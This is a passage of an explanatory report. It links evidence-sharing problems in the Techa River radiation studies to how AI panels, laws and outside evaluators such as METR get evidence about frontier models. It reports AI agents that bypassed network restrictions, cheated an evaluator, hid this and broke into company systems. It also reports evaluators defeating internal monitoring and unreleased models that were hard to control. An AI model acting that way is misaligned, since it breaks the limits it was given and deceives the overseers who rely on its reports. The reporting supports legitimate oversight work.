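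| Study | Doses | What it counted | ERR per gray (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krestinina and colleagues | 2000 | Deaths from solid cancer among 29,873 people | 0.92 (0.2 to 1.7) |
| Krestinina and colleagues | 2000 | Deaths from leukaemia in the same cohort | 4.2 (1.2 to 13) |
| Ostroumova and colleagues | 2000 | 109 breast cancers among 9,908 women | 5.0 (0.8 to 12.8) |
| *Solid cancer mortality in the techa river cohort (1950-2007)* | 2009 | 2,303 deaths from solid cancer | 0.61 (0.04 to 1.27) |
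| Davis and colleagues | 2009 | Solid cancers among 17,435 people | 0.77 (0.13 to 1.5) |
| Preston | 2016 | 3,783 deaths from solid cancer, river and trace | 0.6 (0.18 to 1.07) |
| Mikryukova | 2016 | 925 deaths from lung cancer among 62,592 people | 0.94 (0.01 to 2.19) |

All the intervals lie above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link between dose and cancer. But the studies follow many of the same people, so they are not seven separate confirmations. The estimate for deaths from solid cancer fell between the 2000 and 2009 versions. Higher doses would lower the estimate by spreading the same number of extra deaths over more grays, but the later study also had more years of follow-up.

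Most of the cancers had other causes. With Preston's average dose and risk, the increase in deaths from solid cancer comes to:

0.6 per Gy × 0.037 Gy ≈ 0.022, or about 2 per cent

That is roughly 80 of the 3,783 deaths. A total of that size would vary by about 60 either way by chance, so comparing the cohort's total with the national rate could not detect the effect. The evidence comes from how the death rate rises with dose.

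The lung cancer result is the weakest in the table because its interval almost reaches zero. Mikryukova also looked at subgroups and found a significant link in women, Tatars and Bashkirs, city residents, people whose close relatives had cancer, and those exposed in the trace. Some of these links may be chance findings, because searching through subgroups usually produces a few.

The evidence from the trace is also weaker than the combined figure suggests. In an earlier analysis of its residents up to 2014, the link between dose and cancer deaths was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people who had also been exposed on the Techa.

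Leukaemia has the second-largest estimated risk, after breast cancer, but that estimate dates from 2005. Preston lists a new analysis as future work, along with completing the marrow doses it would need. Researchers have developed better dose factors for strontium in bone but have not yet added them to the simulations.

In *Incidence and Mortality of Solid Cancers in People Exposed In Utero*, Akleyev, Deltour and colleagues (2016) studied 16,821 people whose mothers had lived on the Techa or worked at Mayak, and found no sign that radiation received before birth increased their cancer rate. For each 10 mGy, the rate was 0.99 times as high (0.96 to 1.01). Atomic-bomb survivors exposed in the womb did have more cancer as adults. However, the Urals group was still only about 53 years old on average, with just 369 solid cancers.

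### Slow exposure compared with the atomic bombs

The Techa studies can help test whether risk estimates from Hiroshima and Nagasaki also fit people exposed slowly. If the body repairs damage better when the damage builds up slowly, the same total dose should cause fewer cancers when spread over time. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most national rules follow, has long assumed that the risk per unit of dose is about half as large when doses are low or received slowly.

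The Techa results do not show that slow exposure carries a lower risk than sudden exposure. Preston calls the average risk roughly comparable to that in the bomb survivors, which researchers usually put at about 0.4 to 0.5 per gray for solid cancer. But half of that, 0.2 to 0.25, is also within Preston's interval of 0.18 to 1.07. The results are therefore good evidence that slow exposure can cause cancer, but they cannot yet show whether it is less dangerous than sudden exposure.

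Preston found that excess relative risk in the Urals did not differ significantly between the sexes and rose with age at death. Among the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, the risk is higher in women and falls as people age. It is unclear whether these differences reflect the kind of exposure, other differences between the populations or errors in the data.

UNSCEAR reviewed the Techa cohort in its 2017 report, in an annex on cancer risk from low-dose-rate environmental radiation. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that one ICRP task group is drawing on the Urals studies to reconsider the assumption about slow doses, and that others are using them to update the ICRP's estimates of cancer risk and heart disease. The measurements of villagers have also improved models of how the body handles strontium. *Examples of studies of Techa River populations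 and Mayak worker* (Jokisch, 2024) describes their use in the ICRP's factors for converting an intake into a dose.

### People the studies lost

Of the 47,950 people in the combined cohort, 8,509 had moved out of the study area and researchers had lost track of another 7,369, about a third in total. The authorities had moved some of them away from the river, and many younger people had left to study or work.

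Information about those who left is much poorer. In the breast cancer study, 37 per cent of the women who had moved away could not be confirmed as alive or dead, compared with 8 per cent of those who had stayed. The cause of death was missing for 41 per cent of those known to have died outside the area and 13 per cent of those known to have died inside it. Ostroumova and colleagues therefore counted only the years that women spent in the area. They saw no sign that the losses depended on dose, and concluded that serious bias was unlikely.

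In the study of people exposed before birth, the losses did vary with dose. Of those who had received less than 1 mGy in the womb, 26 per cent had moved away, compared with 51 per cent of those who had received 80 mGy or more. Most people in the higher-dose group were probably children of Mayak workers, and these children left the area more often than villagers' children did. This would distort the result only if those who left had a different cancer risk from those who stayed, which researchers cannot easily check.

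A Russian law on personal data has made it harder to trace people who moved away. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a 2026 study of Mayak workers, followed workers until the end of 2018 if they stayed in the closed city, but only until the end of 2005, when the law came into force, if they left. The law probably makes Techa villagers harder to trace too.

Shared dose errors also make the published intervals too narrow. Shishkina and colleagues describe a simulation of lung cancer in a cohort like Mayak's workers, in which the 95 per cent intervals contained the true risk only about 60 per cent of the time. A correction based on the simulated dose histories raised this to 94 per cent. The 2000 and 2009 versions gave a single dose estimate for each person, so they could not support such a correction. The lower limits from the 2009 doses are already close to zero,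 so wider intervals might well include zero.

### The end of the joint programme

The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to jointly study the health effects of Mayak. By 2019, about 15 American scientists were working with more than 150 Russian scientists and technical staff on a yearly budget of $2.775 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Russian Health Studies Program*. A panel of scientists from both countries reviewed the work, and the European Union funded related projects. The dose project produced 202 journal articles.

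Akleyev (2024), in *Evolution of the Research Performed in the Urals Research Center*, reports that the programme's partners also scanned 102,000 old patient files from the Chelyabinsk clinic, some 1.5 million pages, and microfilmed more than 650,000 pages.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Department of Energy ended its support. The reviewers advised finishing five ongoing projects and publishing the findings. On 24 and 25 May 2024 the ICRP held a closing workshop in Vienna, where Russian and American scientists presented their results together. More than 500 people from over 60 countries registered, and about 50 attended in person.

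The Department of Energy plans to keep the programme's papers and data in its own archive of radiation health studies. Golden (2024) reports in *Data Preservation in the DOE Comprehensive Epidemiologic Data Resource (CEDR)* that the archive had received 380 papers or references, 111 of them only in Russian. The data were to follow in a section closed to the public. Golden gives the Russian programme as an example of the most restricted category, in which the "owner" of a dataset must approve each request. ORISE, the institute that runs the archive, introduced these access rules in July 2025 but has announced no Techa data on its news page. If the owner is the Chelyabinsk centre, which belongs to a Russian federal agency, access will again depend on the government responsible for the contamination.

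Outsiders can still examine the published formulas and test other assumptions about the errors. If they had the dose files, they could also rerun the risk calculations. They can no longer expect to trace a doubtful figure back to a clinic file, add new deaths to the cohort or measure more villagers. The whole-body readings reported in 2024 end in 2021. Time is also short. Preston expected the number of people in the larger cohort who were still alive and under observation to fall from 12,336 in 2017 to about 5,070 in 2030.

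The Chelyabinsk centre is continuing without its American partners. Two of its own staff wrote its 2025 lung cancer study, and a Russian federal programme funded it. Foreign researchers can read the paper but cannot check its 925 deaths against the death certificates.

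## What developers and governments tell AI assessment panels

Researchers who want the Techa data now need its owners' consent. International AI panels are in a similar position, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold most of the evidence about those models. As of December 2026, the two main panels are a UN body and an expert group that grew out of a summit of governments.

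### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, adopting the resolution by consensus, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 members. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must declare financial, professional and personal interests. The first term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

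Panel members serve in a personal capacity, whereas UNSCEAR's scientists represent their governments. Some panel members come from the private sector. A declaration of interests shows who employs them, but does not permit them to disclose what they have learned at work. Angelina Guskova may have been under a similar restriction at UNSCEAR, where she wrote about the people injured at Chernobyl but not those injured at Mayak.

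The panel's task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It can therefore use a company's blog post as freely as a journal article, and its sources do not have to come through a government, a freedom India failed to win for UNSCEAR in 1955. But the 2025 resolution gives the panel no power to demand data and, unlike Resolution 913 (X), does not even call on states to make their studies available. Its one appeal to the private sector is for voluntary support, such as travel money for participants from developing countries.

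The UN General Assembly's resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain. A June 2025 draft mentioned that domain only in describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, but by the 17 July draft the limit applied to the panel's own activities. The limit excludes the military domain, where governments took longest to disclose radioactive releases.

In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Developers largely design the methods used to evaluate their own models, and government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Confidence in a model's safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some companies have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds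 themselves, without external verification. A UN panel that works from existing research will usually see less than government experts do.

Developer secrecy is nevertheless missing from the report's list of evidence gaps. The list gives seven examples, including effects on jobs, the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, energy and water use, and whether governance measures work. Most of these are questions nobody has answered yet. A policymaker who read only the list would not learn that developers already have some answers about their own models and are keeping those answers private.

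Developers cannot get some of the evidence either. When a model's trained parameters are public, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can download it and run it where the developer cannot see how people use it. The state measured the contamination at Mayak and filed the results, so historians could eventually find them, but there may be no comparable records for much of the use of open-weight models.

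### The panel's first incident report

In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

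The panel used disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents had entered another company's systems, so that company also had records of what happened. In that respect the incident was more like Chernobyl, whose cloud crossed a border, than like Mayak. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's computers, the panel would have depended on OpenAI to reveal the incident. The brief acknowledges that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

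The brief makes no recommendations because the Assembly wanted the panel's work to be "non-prescriptive". In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu said that aviation and medicine had learned to manage risk partly through incident reporting.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case. They object that it treated the break-in mainly as a technical failure of the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight, and they criticise the panel's own opacity. The panel did address the company's part, naming neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. The question about the choice of case is harder to answer, because a panel that can study only well-documented incidents will learn most about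 those that companies could not or did not want to hide, and these may not be typical.

### The International AI Safety Report

No UN resolution established the other panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces the panel's mandate to the nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Governments can therefore comment on the report but cannot block a finding, whereas UNSCEAR's members have to agree on a text.

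According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the report's secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The AI Security Institute tests developers' models, so it may know things that the report's writers cannot publish. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also gave the writers feedback. A company reviewer can correct a mistake about the company's models but has no obligation to add unpublished results.

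Like the UN panel, the Safety Report synthesises existing evidence and cannot compel anyone to supply more. It describes the dilemma that gaps in this evidence create for policymakers, who may act too late if they wait for good evidence or choose the wrong measures if they act early. The UN panel makes the same point, but cites the 2026 Safety Report for it, as it does for the point about developer goodwill. Because of these citations, and because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

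### Laws that require incident reports

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents. The duty applies to companies that supply AI for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and separately to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, adds reporting deadlines for the general-purpose models.

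California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it resembles SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | What a panel can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of the system | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No routine access |
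| EU AI Act and code, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | No routine access |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
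| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's yearly report |

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still wrote that suppliers "will have to" meet the EU duty for high-risk systems.

Whether a developer must report something like the Hugging Face break-in depends on how the rules define an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's trained parameters and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke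 this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The panel's account of the break-in mentions no injuries, so only the deception clause seems to fit, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether the risk was materially greater. The break-in fits the EU code more easily, since the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

None of these laws requires anyone to send reports to either panel. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so an outsider cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. The exemption also covers summaries that a panel would want, which large developers must regularly send the state, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The state's yearly summary of incidents will be anonymous and aggregated, which protects companies. But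 few developers are large enough to fall under the law, so officials may have to remove much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which one had an incident.

These reports matter even if no panel reads them, because an official who learns of a dangerous failure can act on it. But a report made within a government does not by itself reach anyone outside it. For example, UNSCEAR never saw the files that Mayak's doctors kept on the plant's workers.

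The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office. Under the Act, this panel can ask the European Commission to request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission decides whether to make the request, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The documents remain subject to confidentiality rules, but scientists still have a way to seek evidence that a company has not volunteered, which neither international panel has.

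Much of what investigators later learned about Mayak and Hanford came from records more than thirty years old. The EU code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. California sets the same minimum for unredacted copies of safety documents that companies publish in redacted form. Under a similar rule, Mayak's managers could have discarded the measurements from 1951 by the end of 1956.

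### What OpenAI's loss record changed

Companies also publish information that no law requires. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which disclosed the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of one. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each correct token, find the negative logarithm and average the results. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its loss is:

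(0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.80

A lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 0.37 for GPT-3.5 to 0.47 for the third model.

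Before this release, outsiders had to judge progress mainly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The UN panel reported in July that models were getting nearly perfect scores on a growing number of benchmarks, so these tests could no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Benchmarks also usually test the finished model, after a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress sped up when models that reason before answering appeared, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Several methods had changed within the same few months, so scores on finished models could not isolate the contribution of pretraining, which many people suspected had stopped improving.

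Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and fitted two straight lines to them. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year:

0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

Two days after the release, outsiders therefore had an estimate of how fast pretraining was progressing, which they could not have made from public test scores. Raschka (2026) welcomed it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as rare evidence from a closed laboratory.

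The cause of the break is less clear than its size. *gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of research results at once around March 2026. The published figures offer some support for this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. At 0.022 a year, the first line takes about three and a half years to fall by the same amount. A large early improvement followed by slow progress would produce that pattern. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. A fast decline that lasted for years would need another explanation, such as AI systems speeding up the research.

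The steep line also covers less than a year, and METR plotted the models by release date. A company that starts releasing its models sooner after training will appear to improve faster for a while, even if its research has not sped up.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability, the ECI and the MCI, did not show the same break from trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesised that the measures differ because models vary in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Loss measures the prediction of single tokens, so it misses this skill.

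Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's numbers, because repeating the measurement would require the original models and the test text, which comes from the company's own code. In this respect, METR's calculation is like UNSCEAR's figure for the Mayak explosion, which came from the Soviet government. METR's calculation is useful and may well be right, but it is not independent evidence of what OpenAI reported.

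The release did encourage another company to publish. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded "in kind" with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share such data, and warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. If companies agreed to limit loss, they could still make models more capable in ways the limit did not measure. Two series are more useful than one, but each company selected its own, and neither has promised to keep publishing if the numbers become embarrassing.

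Competition is the usual reason for withholding such figures. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures more urgent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought the release put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. When METR reviewed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster.

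### The American testing framework

Governments now hold evidence about AI that they do not share. In summer 2026, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

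The government has good reasons to keep test questions and detailed results secret. A model can memorise published answers, as the UN panel warns, and a developer that had seen a test could train a model to pass it. Publishing detailed results could also show criminals which model is best at a dangerous task. These reasons apply much less to how many models the government has tested, what kinds of risk it tests for, or what happens when a model fails. Without this information, a panel cannot tell whether the government delayed a model because it found a danger or because the tests took longer than planned. It also cannot tell whether a model released on time passed a demanding test or an easy one.

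The United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a panel without American test results lacks official evidence on a large share of them. UNSCEAR was in a similar position when the members that had plutonium plants sent it nothing about them. A panel today at least knows that the testing framework exists and can ask about it.

### The cryptography announcement

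The case for secrecy is stronger when the information could be used as a weapon. On 2 December 2026 the US government warned that discoveries by AI companies affected the security of some encryption now in use. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) quotes this warning and a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI issued a few days later. The companies had separately found weaknesses in part of the encryption that internet users rely on, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

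Publishing the method would help attackers at once, while replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and phone networks takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI still told people how to protect themselves. They said the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected, and that they would finish their own switch to them in the first half of 2027. Engineers can install the new encryption without knowing how to break the old. The companies disclosed the reason for switching and withheld only the details of the method, whereas the authorities on the Techa banned the use of the river but hid the radioactivity that was the reason for the ban.

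The US government issued its own statement, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the companies' word. But because of the secrecy, organisations that cannot replace everything at once do not know which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers cannot look for weaknesses that the companies missed. The reason for secrecy should also weaken as networks switch to the new standards, although attackers who have stored old encrypted messages could still use a published method to read them. Governments kept some of the records on Mayak, Hanford and the French tests closed long after the related weapons work had ended, so it would help if the companies set a date for reviewing what they can publish.

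An assessment panel could judge what the discovery shows about AI without seeing the attack itself. It would need to know roughly how much computing the models used, how much people helped them, and who had checked the result. A developer could give a panel most of this in confidence without helping an attacker. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, but its founding resolution has no rules for protecting confidential evidence, so a cautious developer has little reason to offer any.

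## Outside tests, granted access and staff accounts as evidence about AI

Some outside evaluators and recently departed employees know things that AI developers have not published. Evaluators test the models and sometimes work inside a company for weeks, and some employees talk after they resign. Their evidence can correct a developer's own account, but the developer often decides how much they can see or repeat.

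### Tests that anyone can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model and publish the result without asking the developer. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way, running them on its own servers and comparing them with American models. Another laboratory can check such a result years later on exactly the same model. Outsiders can also test models that a company offers only online, but the company may change the model or its filters between tests.

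One widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 one of the main researchers behind it, writing for METR (2026), warned that people overstate its precision and often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, so they were doubling about every:

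9 months ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 3.5 months

UNSCEAR's latest study of public exposure took four years, and an AI panel that took as long would be describing models that hardly anyone still used.

Models may also have been trained on the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR draws on, have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the models' training data. Those are about 34 per cent of HCAST's tasks, and it is unclear how many of them are among the 97 that METR used. Training on the solutions would make models look more capable than they are, but it would distort a comparison between two models less if both had been trained on the same solutions.

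### Models that stay inside the companies

Public tests do not cover unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic rated Model 2 as only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which the British government had been able to test, so an outsider who had tested Mythos 5 would have had a fair idea in July of how capable Anthropic's best model was.

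By November this was probably no longer true. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees doubted the companies could ever release these models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

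This many sources are good evidence that the models exist and that staff are worried about them, but poor evidence of how much more powerful the models are, since "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many had used the models and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Any specialist can read the proof, which sets a minimum for what that model and its user could do together. But the company chose to publish it, and one success does not show how often the same model failed.

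### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to learn more about internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July, including Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any damage. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

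METR read the unpublished version of Anthropic's Risk Report and, in October, reviewed its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. They say that Anthropic made no cuts and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

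Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

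A reader of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and more careful reading would not have revealed the mistake. The review corrects this impression but does not give the examples, so the reader has to trust METR's judgement of them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) sums up the review in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that risk is low. The finding of low risk should reassure people only about the models of July. If the risk was low because those models could not do enough harm, the finding does not carry over to the far stronger models that Mills's sources described four months later.

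The public version of Anthropic's report also included embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on it to describe an eleven-month lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop a model helping to build biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures whether the company left out a worse lapse.

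### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had much better access for a second study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which amounts to about 27 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

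METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of capability, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The lower figure may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, or Anthropic models being less tuned to standard tests than competitors' models. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

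Much of this range did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate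 but omitted the company's uncertainty about it.

The doubt affected a safety decision. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's review of the previous edition, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

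Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the acceleration study, but the contract allowed METR to say so and to state whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it. Without the missing evidence, an international panel could cite METR's conclusion but could not reach its own.

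Evaluators learn more when they can test a company's systems themselves. The foreign experts at Chernobyl brought their own dosimeters instead of relying only on Soviet maps, and AI evaluators have similarly tested companies' monitoring. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, published similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. A company that withheld its own examples of monitoring failures could not have hidden these weaknesses from the evaluators who found them, though it might have stopped them from publishing.

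### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require some of METR's evaluators to stand aside.

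Critics are right that METR lacks authority, since it can report a problem but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. The argument that social ties influence METR's findings is weaker, because METR has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic's reports supported their conclusions. But a friendly evaluator could still choose not to pursue a question, and published disagreements cannot rule that out.

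The people who know enough to investigate a developer have often worked for one. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced a move to METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. A former insider knows which records to ask for, but will also be judging former colleagues' work.

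METR has studied several companies together, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might operate outside their control. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. So the heavy cuts to METR's later study of Anthropic are not typical of all such work, and may reflect how valuable the details would be to competitors.

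### What a government institute can test and publish

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access to them. When it described its approach in February 2024, it said it was not a regulator and would publish only some of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything sensitive for national security.

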